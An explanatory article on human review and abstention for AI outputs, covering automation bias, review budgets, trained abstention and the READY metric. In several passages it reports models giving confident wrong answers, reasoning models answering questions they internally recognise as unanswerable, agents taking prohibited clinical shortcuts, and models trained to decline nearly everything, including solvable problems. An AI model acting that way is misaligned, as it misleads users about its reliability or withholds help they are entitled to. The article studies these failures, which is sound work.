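A number affects people's estimates more when they see it before the evidence than after it. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested this with 312 people on a general estimation task. On average, estimates covered 51% of the distance from the number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% when it came after the evidence. If the number was 40 and the true value 100, the average estimates would be about 71 and 81.

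A hospital could apply this by having the pharmacist read the prescription and write down a dose before seeing the model's, so that the comparison is between two independent readings. But the pharmacist would have to do the whole task again, so this may be worthwhile only for the most dangerous drugs.

Another option is to show reviewers the case against an answer. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's initial answer and did better when it was wrong. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and the probabilities they gave for their final answers were less accurate. In a second experiment, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, so extra time and a search engine are not enough to make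 someone a good reviewer.

Confidence information can help if it draws reviewers' attention to the cases that need checking. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial did not test the effect of each part separately. Showing the answering model's own confidence might work less well, because a model can be highly confident in its errors, and a green light beside a wrong answer could make the reviewer less careful.

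Models that act as reviewers have a similar weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change a model judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims can also remove helpful corrections.

### Why rare errors are harder to notice

People who search for something rare tend to answer "no" more often and so miss more of what they are looking for, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, although they knew the 10% figure in advance. They missed a smaller share when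 cancerous cells were more common.

Adding reviewers did not help, because the effect biases everyone in the same direction. If each person misses 51.1% of the cancerous cells, a majority vote of seven independent people will miss about 52%. The majority vote in the experiment also missed more than the average individual did.

Epping and colleagues then tried remedies with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. The platform mixes in images with known answers and tells people whether they got them right. When half of these feedback images showed a cancerous cell, instead of 20%, people missed fewer in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. With cancerous cells in 20% of the feedback images, groups of nine missed about 28% of the cancerous cells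 when they answered yes or no, but only about 9% when Epping and colleagues recalibrated and averaged their probabilities. False alarms rose, but only to about 3%.

Checking less carefully when errors are rare can also be reasonable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafts of company figures to check. The instructions counted looking up one line as 3 minutes and missing an error as 10 hours. Checking everything in a draft would take 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The model checked more when it knew errors were more common, though not in the pattern the theory predicted.

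The prevalence effect is another reason to sort outputs before people see them, because reviewers who hardly ever find an error might well stop expecting any. The effect can also make random audits of accepted outputs less accurate, since errors are rarest there. If a pharmacist misses half of the wrong doses and an audit finds an error rate of 1%, the true rate is about 2%. A hospital can measure the miss rate by adding doses it knows are wrong, as long as it removes them afterwards.

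### Three hundred outputs and twelve hours

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day and sends 30% of them for checking. At four minutes each, the 300 checks take 20 hours. If the reviewers have 12 hours between them, they can check 180 outputs, and the system has to handle the other 120 another way.

The consequences depend on how many errors the outputs contain. Suppose 75 of the 300 doubtful outputs and 14 of the 700 that the system accepts unchecked are wrong. Suppose also that reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see and never change a correct output to a wrong one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) assumes the same 80% rate in its simulation of reviewing food benefit payments.

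| What happens | Wrong outputs used per day | Right outputs lost per day | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have all 20 hours | 29 | 0 | None |
| The other 120 wait | 29, once reviewed | 0 | Grows every day |
| The system accepts a random 120 | 53 | 0 | None |
| The system accepts the 120 least doubtful, with 15 errors | 41 | 0 | None |
| The system rejects a random 120 | 23 | 90 | None |
| Reviewers rush all 300 and catch half the errors | about 52 | 0 | None |

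Letting outputs wait for review preserves quality in theory, but the backlog grows by eight hours of work a day. After 20 working days it contains 2,400 outputs, so a new one waits more than 13 days for review. Accepting a random 120 of the outputs due for review each day instead raises coverage from 70% to 82% and selective risk from 2% to 5.4%.

Reviewers who rush have 2.4 minutes per output. They would have to catch at least 48% of the errors to do as well as careful reviews of a random 180 outputs, and 64% to match careful reviews of the 180 most doubtful ones. At the same costs as before, rejecting a random 120 outputs costs 3,200 a day in total, and accepting them costs 5,300. A service that has to answer everyone may not be able to reject outputs.

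Twenty hours would not always be enough either. If each output has an independent 30% chance of needing a check, at least 315 outputs will need one on about one day in six, adding an hour or more of work. The reviewers need some spare time to clear the backlog from those days.

Sometimes the easiest way to save reviewers' time is to generate fewer drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals in New York used drafted replies to patients' messages. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. The four-minute figure may also be too low where reviewers have to rewrite the drafts. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages in which drafts often created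 more editing work than they saved.

### Which outputs to check first

When reviewers are short of time, each check takes the place of another one, so what matters is how much each check saves. With *p* the chance that an output is right, *A* the cost of accepting an error and *R* the cost of losing a right answer, a perfect check saves

$$\min\bigl((1-p)A,\;pR\bigr)$$

before its own cost. With *A* = 100 and *R* = 10, it saves 5 at *p* = 0.50, 9 at *p* = 0.91 and 2 at *p* = 0.98. The best outputs to check are therefore those near 0.91, not the most doubtful ones, which the system can reject at little cost. In the formulas for the cut-offs, a manager can raise the price of a check until only 180 outputs a day fall in the checking band. If the system cannot reject anything, the saving is (1 − *p*)*A*, and the most doubtful outputs come first.

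This calculation assumes that reviewers can deal with every error equally well. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, drop that assumption and rank outputs by

$$\text{review value}=\frac{r\,c\,h}{q}$$

where *r* is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, *c* is how readily a reviewer could correct it from the evidence, *h* is the severity of the error and *q* is the cost of the review. They set *c* and *h* by hand for five types of error. A wrong number has *c* = 1 and *h* = 1, because the right number is in the source. A claim that goes beyond the scope of its evidence has *c* = 0.09 and *h* = 2, because there may be no single way to fix it. A wrong number with a risk of 0.6 therefore has a review value of 0.6, while an overstated claim with a risk of 0.9 has a value of only 0.16. Ranking by risk alone would put the overstated claim first.

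The test used 720 answers built from public data on company accounts and scientific claims. Half were wrong. Reviewers could check 144 of the 720 answers (20%), and every review counted equally toward that limit. Even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the 360 errors unreviewed.

| | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers that a review could correct | about 43 | about 102 |
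| Wrong answers remaining after correction | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Unreviewed errors, weighted by severity | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The two rankings sent reviewers almost the same number of errors, but reviewers could correct more than twice as many when the ranking was by review value. The other ranking did better on severity, because ranking by review value sent reviewers nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the overstated claims, which count as twice as severe.

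The advantage depends on assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix. The main test used fixed rules instead of human reviewers, and these treated every wrong number as correctable and every overstated claim as uncorrectable. Park and colleagues calculate *c* by multiplying two hand-set scores for whether the evidence shows what to change and whether there is a single clear correction. When they raised both scores by 0.2, the share of wrong answers remaining rose to 88.8%, slightly higher than when ranking by risk.

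Withholding a wrong answer also does not reduce the measure of remaining errors. A reviewer who sees that a claim is overstated but cannot rewrite it could still stop it from reaching the user. If reviewers could withhold every wrong answer they found, the two rankings would remove almost the same number of errors, and ranking by risk would leave fewer severe ones. Ranking by review value makes most sense where a reviewer has to supply a corrected answer, as when the dose field in a hospital record cannot be left blank.

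## Rejecting an output and training models to decline

Some outputs are too doubtful to use and not worth a reviewer's time. The surrounding system can withhold such an output after the model has written it, or developers can train the model to respond "I don't know" instead. A team can mark a sample of withheld answers to see how many were right, but a model trained to decline often produces no answer to mark.

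### What the user receives

Suppose a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The example comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. The owner might receive:

- *No answer*: "I don't know", or a notice that no answer is available.
- *A partial answer*: multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by 5 mg.
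- *A request for information*: how much does the dog weigh?
- *A referral*: ask the vet.

A system that has only a low confidence score can withhold an answer or refer the question elsewhere, but it can't ask for missing information because the score doesn't show what is missing. The model itself could ask, but often doesn't. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed a key detail from 142 factual questions, leaving questions such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models, including Gemma 4 31B, asked for clarification or declined on 34% of these and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52% were wrong, and only 27% of the wrong ones contained a hedge such as "I think".

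### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right earns more points on average than declining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers this way.

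Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. The second scores higher on accuracy, 64% to 60%, although it also gives 36 wrong answers. Developers who select or train models by accuracy will therefore favour the model that guesses.

Deducting points for errors changes this. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

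$$p-L(1-p),\qquad\text{which is above 0 only if}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With *L* = 4, answering pays only above 0.8. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.5, and one with a 90% chance has +0.5. The guesser's total falls to −80, while the other model keeps its 60 points. (This is the earlier cut-off between accepting and rejecting, with a lost right answer costing 1 and an accepted error costing *L*.)

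Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to state such a penalty in their instructions. But a stated penalty may have little effect on a model that has already learned to guess. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) offered 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an "I don't know" option on 1,273 medical exam questions. None chose it, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. On graduate science questions, which were much harder for the models, GPT-4o declined to answer 5% of the time with no penalty and 21% with a penalty of 100.

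### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues' training method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*L* for a wrong answer. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each value of *L* and tested the copies on 2,538 hard mathematics competition problems.

| Penalty *L* | Answering pays above | Right | Declined | Wrong | Selective risk |
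|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and hardly any right ones. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lost about eight right answers for each error it prevented, so the increase makes sense only where an error does at least roughly eight times as much harm as a right answer does good.

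A weaker model has to decline far more questions. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B got about half of a set of medical questions right. With *L* = 5, it answered only 7% of them, and 87% of those answers were right. With *L* = 10, it declined 99.6% of the questions.

An abstention can also trigger a call to another model. In Mohamadi and colleagues' cascade, the model with the highest penalty tries each question first, and when a model abstains, the question passes to the model with the next lower penalty. On the mathematics problems, the full cascade got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 calls. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the unpenalised model got 91.1% right. The cascade therefore used fewer calls but was not more accurate, although Mohamadi and colleagues write in their abstract that it outperforms such voting.

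The cascade did better without its last, unpenalised model. It then got 88.5% right, the same as the unpenalised model alone, and 6.9% wrong, compared with 11.4% for that model. Asking the same model again after it declines is riskier. On logic puzzles, allowing one model up to 64 attempts raised its right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but also its wrong answers from 3% to 7%.

Training with three rewards can also go wrong. At *L* = 20, the model for logic puzzles learned to decline everything. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain why. As a model comes to decline almost every time, it makes so few attempts that training has hardly anything to learn from, and the pressure to start answering again fades. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

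$$(1-c)\log P(\text{right})+c\log\bigl(1-P(\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

where *c*, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of caution. The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so a model cannot do well by always declining.

On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems and reduced right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. But at least a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong, because it had answered at most 20.9% of the problems correctly before and therefore at most 17.8% afterwards.

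### Trained abstention against a confidence cut-off

A team could instead leave the model as it is and withhold answers with low confidence scores. The two approaches are hard to compare. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers only 4.95% correctly, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

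The fair way to compare the two approaches is to adjust the confidence cut-off until both answer the same share of questions, and then compare their error rates. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues did this for three training methods, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The cut-offs in the table use scores from a probe.

| Method trained to decline | Its selective risk | Cut-off on the original model | Cut-off on a model trained only for accuracy |
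|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL, which uses the same rewards as Reinforced Hesitation with *L* = 1, beat a cut-off on the original model, but it was no better at choosing which questions to decline. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those declined by a cut-off on semantic entropy. TruthRL did better because its training also improved its answers. Its advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues trained a model for accuracy alone and then applied a cut-off.

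The lead over TruthRL is small and comes entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two, TruthRL was slightly better on average. The stronger argument for a cut-off is that it gives more control over coverage. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for declining, and in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than five percentage points, whereas a cut-off can produce any coverage from a single model.

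Mohamadi and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both found that training a model to abstain worked better than applying a cut-off to the confidence it states in words. With *L* = 10, Reinforced Hesitation answered more of the mathematics problems than the cut-off (66% against 45%) and had a lower selective risk (4.2% against 5.7%). Stated confidence may have been a weaker signal than the probe, or trained abstention may help more in mathematics than on factual questions. A team choosing between the approaches should at least try a good probe first.

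### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Training a model to reason at length improves its answers but can make it worse at declining. AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, because they lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models from early 2025 with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt or invented the missing detail in their reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally recognise an unsolvable problem but fail to say so.

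The effect has persisted in some later open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of models with up to 32 billion parameters and found the same weakness in the reasoning versions. The models usually detected missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway. Reasoning training doesn't have to make abstention worse, since a training reward for stopping at that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

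Some current models decline readily when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports how often a model answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part, on the questions it did not get right. The lowest rate is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports a rate of 88% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro Preview on an older set of questions.

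The rate should be read alongside accuracy, since a model with only 1.7 billion parameters ranks third with 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. The net score uses *L* = 1. With *L* = 4, Claude would score about 31, and a model with a 4% rate could match that by getting only about 41% of the questions right. The test covers gaps in the models' knowledge, so it doesn't show whether they would notice that the dog's weight is missing.

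### Stopping midway through the reasoning

A system can also stop a model before it finishes. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that estimates after every token the chance that the final answer will be right. Davidov and colleagues trained the probe on finished attempts, labelling every point in an attempt by whether its final answer was right. If the estimate falls below a cut-off, the system stops the model and declines. The cut-off represents the value of the alternative. If handing the problem to a person is worth as much as a 30% chance of a right answer, the cut-off is 0.3.

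Davidov and colleagues proved that, with exact estimates, this rule does at least as well on average as letting every attempt finish or deciding before the model starts. It can do worse than a single later check if it stops a doubtful attempt that would have recovered, for example by correcting an earlier mistake.

The tests used two older, small models. On competition problems, Phi-3-mini got 16% right when it always finished. When the system stopped 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, against 34% for the best method that decided whether to abstain before the model started answering. Waiting for more evidence reduced the token savings. At a 10% abstention rate, the method saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding at the start.

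### The cost of declining too often

A system can be highly accurate on the answers it keeps and still lose many right ones. When the system stopped 90% of attempts, Phi-3-mini correctly answered only 6.4% of all the problems, so the system discarded 60% of the right answers the model would have given. Mohamadi and colleagues describe a logic puzzle that the unpenalised model solved every time but the model trained with *L* = 10 declined in 72% of attempts. The reasons models give for declining are also little help in identifying such losses. Of 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues analysed, 59% cited time or effort, and the wording was similar whether or not a less cautious model could usually solve the problem.

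Scoring an abstention as 0 also assumes that nothing happens to the user afterwards, but someone who gets no answer may turn to a worse source. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and declines because the cut-off is 0.8, and the user then follows a forum post with a 50% chance of being right. With *L* = 4, the expected score is −0.5 for the model's answer and −1.5 for the forum post. Declining helps this user only if the next source is more reliable than the model, so referring the user to a pharmacist may help more than just saying "I don't know". These studies tested models without following users, so it is unclear how often people turn to worse sources.

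The opposite risk is that users come to trust every answer a cautious model gives. Davidov and colleagues warn that people may assume a model always declines when it is uncertain.

Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. Sadi and colleagues cite work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues showing that models perform worse for users who seem less educated or less fluent in English. That finding concerns answer quality, but a confidence cut-off could also lead to more refusals for these users. Even perfectly calibrated scores can produce uneven refusals. Suppose every answer about a common disease scores 0.85 and every answer about a rare one scores 0.75. A cut-off of 0.8 would reject every answer for patients with the rare disease and none for patients with the common one, although three quarters of the rejected answers would have been right.

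## Measuring the errors and cost of a whole policy

Selective risk measures errors only among accepted outputs, and Ali and colleagues warn against reading their orthopaedic rule's result as an improvement across all 5,000 notes. To judge a whole policy, a team has to follow every output to its final outcome and count what the policy released, lost and spent.

### One policy from start to finish

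Suppose a policy sorts 1,000 outputs as follows, and someone later establishes which were right.

| Action | Outputs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 600 | 594 | 6 |
| Check | 300 | 236 | 64 |
| Reject | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 150 |

Coverage is 60% and the check rate is 30%. Selective risk is 6/600, or 1%. The false acceptance rate is 6/150, or 4%, and the false rejection rate is 20/850, or about 2.4%.

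None of these figures depends on how good the check is. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong outputs and passes 95% of right ones. The error rate among everything the system releases is then

$$\frac{6+0.2\times 64}{600+0.2\times 64+0.95\times 236}=\frac{18.8}{837}\approx 2.2\%$$

This is more than twice the selective risk. About two thirds of the wrong outputs that reach users have passed a check.

The next table adds the costs from the earlier examples: 100 for releasing a wrong output, 10 for losing a right one and 4 for a check.

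| Policy | Wrong outputs released | Right outputs lost | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 150 | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 850 | 0 | 8,500 |
| Check everything | 30 | 42.5 | 1,000 | about 7,400 |
| Accept 600, check 300, reject 100 | 18.8 | 31.8 | 300 | about 3,400 |
| Accept 600, reject 400 | 6 | 256 | 0 | about 3,200 |

The three-way policy costs less than half as much as checking every output. It also releases fewer errors, because the check would have passed 16 of the 80 wrong outputs that the policy rejects.

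Rejecting the 300 doubtful outputs instead of checking them would be slightly cheaper still. They are right 79% of the time on average, and a check with these failure rates is worth its cost only above 81%. But users would receive 600 outputs instead of 837, and checking becomes cheaper if losing a right answer costs more than about 11. Few teams know their costs well enough to choose between the two policies based on a 7% difference.

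The check's overall accuracy also isn't enough to estimate the policy's cost. This check makes about 25 mistakes in 300. The policy would cost about 4,500 if all of them were missed errors, but about 2,200 if all were right outputs rejected. A team therefore needs to know both the share of wrong outputs that pass the check and the share of right outputs that fail it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured both rates for models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The first rate was higher in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

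### The risk-coverage curve and what it hides

The figures so far describe one pair of cut-offs. To compare signals over all cut-offs, researchers draw a *risk-coverage curve*. They rank the outputs by score, accept the top one, then the top two, and so on, and plot selective risk against coverage. With a useful signal, the curve starts low and climbs to the overall error rate at full coverage. The area under it, AURC, is its average height:

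$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ highest scores}}{k}$$

A lower area under the risk-coverage curve is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets this area as the expected selective risk when the coverage is picked at random. For a hospital that plans to accept 50% to 70% of its outputs, the area therefore mostly reflects coverages the hospital does not plan to use.

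AURC also gives confident errors great weight. Among 1,000 outputs, an error in the most confident one adds about 11 times as much to the area as an error in the 500th most confident. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC can therefore favour a system that is both less accurate and worse at ranking its outputs. The table gives an example with 20 outputs per system.

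| System | Places of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 19, 20 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.188 | 0.054 |
| B | 10, 12, 13, 15 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.109 | 0.080 |

System B has the better AURC, although A has higher accuracy and AUROC. At 60% coverage, A accepts one error among 12 outputs and B accepts two. At 40% coverage, A accepts one error among eight outputs and B accepts none. The choice between them depends on what share of outputs the team wants to accept, so it can't be made from an average over all coverages.

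The last column is the measure that Traub and colleagues propose instead. At each cut-off it counts the wrong accepted outputs as a share of all outputs, not only of accepted ones, and then averages over coverage. If *a* is accuracy, the result is

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Under AUGRC, an error on the most confident output counts only twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six image datasets. On one dataset, the most confident errors were mostly on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, so a few faulty labels can have a large effect on AURC.

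AUROC has a different limitation, which is that it does not measure how many outputs are wrong. If the three classes in the worked policy are used as scores, with ties counting half, the AUROC is 0.90. Tripling the number of wrong outputs in every class would not change the AUROC, but it would raise selective risk from 1% to 2.9%.

AURC values from different papers may not be comparable either. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that AURC depends on how researchers normalise the area and whether they pool results from separately calibrated models. *Excess AURC* subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have. This is meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but Traub and colleagues note that it does not do so fully. For a team with a fixed error limit, *target calibration error* is a more direct measure. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient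 for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) defines it as the average gap between the selective risk a cut-off was meant to give and the selective risk on test data.

A good area or AUROC also does not guarantee that a suitable cut-off exists. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) counted how many different levels of acceptance a score allows in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence allowed between 1 and 13. On one language task, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence allowed only two, so an operator could not accept just the most confident 70%. Asking ten narrower questions and combining the answers gave 228 levels and ranked outputs about as well, but took ten calls per input.

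### READY and the cost of reaching a target

A manager usually needs to know how much human work it takes to reach an acceptable error rate. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI tools in regulated firms, treats the share of output that a person must still inspect as the commercially relevant measure. In September 2026, researchers at the data company Scale AI published READY, a method that measures this share for a stated reliability target.

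Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate the model and its reviewers as one system. If *c* is coverage, *a* the accuracy of accepted outputs and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

$$\text{reliability}=c\,a+(1-c)\,h$$

Sixteen agent systems were tested on 750 cases from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on de-identified records from one American medical centre. Each system is a language model with software that lets it search records and run calculations. A typical case asks whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the blood results, apply the clinical definition and answer "yes", "no", "indeterminate" for lack of data, or "indeterminate" because the evidence is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence, which is the routing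 signal. A correct "indeterminate" counts as a right answer.

READY then works as follows:

1. It divides the cases at random into a development half and a test half of 375 each, the same for every system.
2. On the development half, it finds the confidence cut-off that needs the least review while reaching the target reliability plus a margin of five percentage points.
3. It freezes that cut-off and applies it to the test half.
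4. It calculates a lower limit that the true reliability exceeds with 95% confidence. The system qualifies only if this limit reaches the target.

The table shows seven of the systems at a target of 76%.

| System | Accuracy without review (development half) | AUROC (development half) | Share reviewed | Reliability (test half) | Lower limit | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
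| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | Yes |

Accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a system's confidence separated right from wrong verdicts. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had a correlation of −0.12 with AUROC, which measures this separation, and −0.80 with AURC, which depends partly on accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but 147 test cases needed review with GPT-5.4 and 111 with Sonnet 5.

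This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Chatrath and colleagues chose these two systems because their accuracy was similar and their signal quality differed on the development half. The cut-offs that determine the review shares came from the same half. Each system had about 100 wrong verdicts there, so each AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.06, and some of the 0.08 gap may be chance. The accuracies were also close only in that half. On all 750 cases, Sonnet 5 was right 73.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 71.1%, which implies about 75% and 69% on the test half.

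Review costs can easily outweigh the price of the model. A run costs $0.92 on average with Sonnet 5 and $0.73 with GPT-5.4, but Sonnet 5 is cheaper overall once a review costs more than about $2. A clinician's review of a patient record surely costs more than that. However, READY does not include the cost of the remaining errors. At a target of 76%, nearly a quarter of the final verdicts may be wrong, which would be unacceptable for most clinical decisions.

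The share reviewed at a single target can also be misleading. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had the better signal, yet Qwen needed almost twice as much review. This was because Qwen stated a limited number of confidence values, and the nearest usable cut-off took it 11 points past the target. At a target of 71%, Qwen needed less review than MiniMax (22.7% against 33.9%). Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different values, and on the development half no cut-off was good enough except reviewing everything.

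*READY or Not* also tested a cruder rule, which sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person and applied a confidence cut-off to the rest. Chatrath and colleagues expected this to waste reviewers' time, but it needed slightly less review on average (48.9% against 53.0% over all targets), because "indeterminate" verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for "yes" and "no". Using the type of verdict together with the confidence score would probably work better than either rule alone.

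The other analysis counted a verdict as right only if the agent had avoided prohibited shortcuts, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone. Agents took such shortcuts in about 22% of runs. Under this stricter definition, average review over all targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. Sonnet 5 then needed 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%, which halved the gap between them.

### The assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time

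Nobody reviewed the cases that READY sent to people. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that review would give the right verdict 90% of the time, regardless of the case. Under this assumption, no policy's reliability can exceed 90%, because reliability is averaged over accepted and reviewed cases, and every system's accepted verdicts were less than 90% accurate at every coverage.

The cap affects lower targets too. With the five-point margin, a target of 85% requires 90% on the development half, so every system sends more than 90% of its cases to people at that target. On the test half, 15 of the 16 systems had a cut-off that reached 85% with 30% to 85% of cases reviewed. Much of the extra review at high targets therefore comes from combining the margin with the cap, not from the agents.

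The benchmark's data suggest that 90% is optimistic. Two clinicians judged the same 25 cases and disagreed on five. At most one of them was right on each of those five, so their average accuracy was at most 90%. They also worked from three models' reports instead of searching the records themselves. Cases that a policy sends to people are likely to be harder than average. Clinicians matched the reference verdict in only 18 of 24 cases where the models that produced it had split two to one. Reviewers who see an agent's verdict may also follow it when it is wrong, as in the experiments on automation bias.

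READY shows how much depends on this assumption by reporting the lowest review accuracy at which each policy would still qualify. Sonnet 5's policy needs 67.7% and GPT-5.4's needs 80.5%. At 75% accuracy, only five of the 15 qualifying policies would still qualify. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed 80% accuracy and chose new cut-offs, the average review rate rose to 76%, and no policy that accepted anything unchecked qualified for a target above 77.5%.

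### Why GLM-5.2 failed

GLM-5.2 needed the least review of any system, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was above the target. It accepted 334 of the 375 test cases and got about 249 of them right, or 74.6%. With a sample of that size, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 70.3%. Combining this with the 41 reviewed cases gives

$$\frac{334}{375}\times 0.703+\frac{41}{375}\times 0.90\approx 0.725$$

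which is below 0.76. Better reviewers could not rescue the policy, because even perfect review of 41 cases would raise the lower limit only to about 73.6%.

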